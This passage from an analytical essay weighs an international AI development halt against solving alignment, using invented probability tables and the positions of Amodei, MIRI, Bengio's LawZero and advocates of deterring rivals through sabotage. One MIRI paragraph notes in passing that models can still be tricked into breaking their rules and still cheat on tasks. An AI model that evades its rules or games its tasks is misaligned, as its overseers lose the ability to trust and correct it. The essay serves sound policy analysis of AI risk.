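| Length of halt | Chance of lasting at 5% a year | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60% | 5.6% |
| 20 years | 36% | 2.9% |

All the inputs are invented, and the comparison leaves out a lot, including the need to align agents when the halt ends. Suppose the extra years raise the chance of alignment to 90% and the chance of universal adoption to 95%. The chance that a ten-year halt lasts and then ends well is 0.599 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 51.2%, which is below the 56% for going ahead without a halt.

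But a halt that collapses could still be followed by a good outcome. If a collapse just puts the world back where it started, with a 56% chance of a good outcome, that possibility adds 22.5 percentage points, bringing the total to nearly 74% and making the halt clearly better than no halt. The halt would be worse only if a collapse left less than a 12% chance of a good outcome, perhaps because it happened when a secret project succeeded. The chance of a good outcome after a collapse matters more the longer a halt has to last. For a twenty-year halt with the same prospects at the end, that threshold is about 40%.

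The yearly risk that an agreement collapses may rise as better algorithms make cheating easier. If it starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each year, the agreement has a 37% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 60% if the risk stays at 5%.

The 80% chance of adoption may be too high, since twenty independent builders would each have to be almost 99% likely to adopt the method. A low alignment tax would help, as would defences that could contain the few who refused.

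Comparing how tractable the two are also leaves out what people would gain or lose from pursuing each. A halt would delay new medicines, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But an agent aligned with its user's wishes could still serve a dictator or a terrorist. The MIRI drafters point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states, so people who aren't worried about misalignment might support one.

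The largest omission is the possibility that governments never agree to a halt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will, and that a failed attempt does no harm. With the ten-year figures above, trying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 56% to almost 58%. Raising researchers' chance of solving alignment from 70% to just over 72% would have the same effect. Anyone deciding where to put more effort should therefore ask which improvement is easier to achieve, even if a halt is much less likely than success at alignment.

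Surveys give little help in judging whether coordination is more tractable than alignment. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI drafters cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Their answers don't show whether they thought alignment or coordination was harder, because such an outcome could follow either from a failure to solve alignment or from a builder who skipped it. The drafters also cite forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, with medians from 2028 to 2033. These forecasts help estimate how long researchers have to align agents, and METR's November findings make the early end of the range look more plausible.

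### How the four views rank the two tasks

Amodei thinks that restraint cannot hold and that alignment is the more tractable task. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does want laws to limit the speed of development, so he now considers a slowdown much more achievable than a halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his September plan, and asks whether the industry should be trusted to police itself.

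Amodei should become less confident in alignment if methods that work on one generation of models keep failing on the next. If the United States and China let each other's inspectors into even a few large data centres, he should become less sure that a halt is infeasible.

Supporters of a verified halt at MIRI consider a halt more tractable than alignment. They admit that the political will for a halt doesn't exist, but they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They point out that much easier problems remain unsolved, since users can still trick models into breaking their rules and models still cheat on tasks. They should be more optimistic about alignment if researchers correctly predicted the behavior of much stronger models for several generations in a row. They would have to be less optimistic about a halt if scattered groups began training dangerous models on hardware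 that no inspector could find, though this wouldn't make alignment any easier.

Bengio and colleagues hope that an honest predictor would make both coordination and alignment easier, so they don't rank one against the other. An agreement to forgo agents will look more achievable if LawZero's demonstrations, planned for 2027, show that the predictor can do much of what customers want from agents. But if customers immediately start running it in loops to get work done, the problem of aligning agents will return.

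Those who would rely on threats of sabotage in effect rank deterrence above both a treaty built on trust and a race to align superintelligence first. Sabotage doesn't require a rival's consent, and a rival has little reason to feel safe just because an American superintelligence obeys Americans. Their case would be stronger if a government detected a dangerous project abroad and got it stopped without a war. It would be much weaker if a powerful system appeared before any foreign intelligence agency knew about the project, which would also weaken the case for a treaty.
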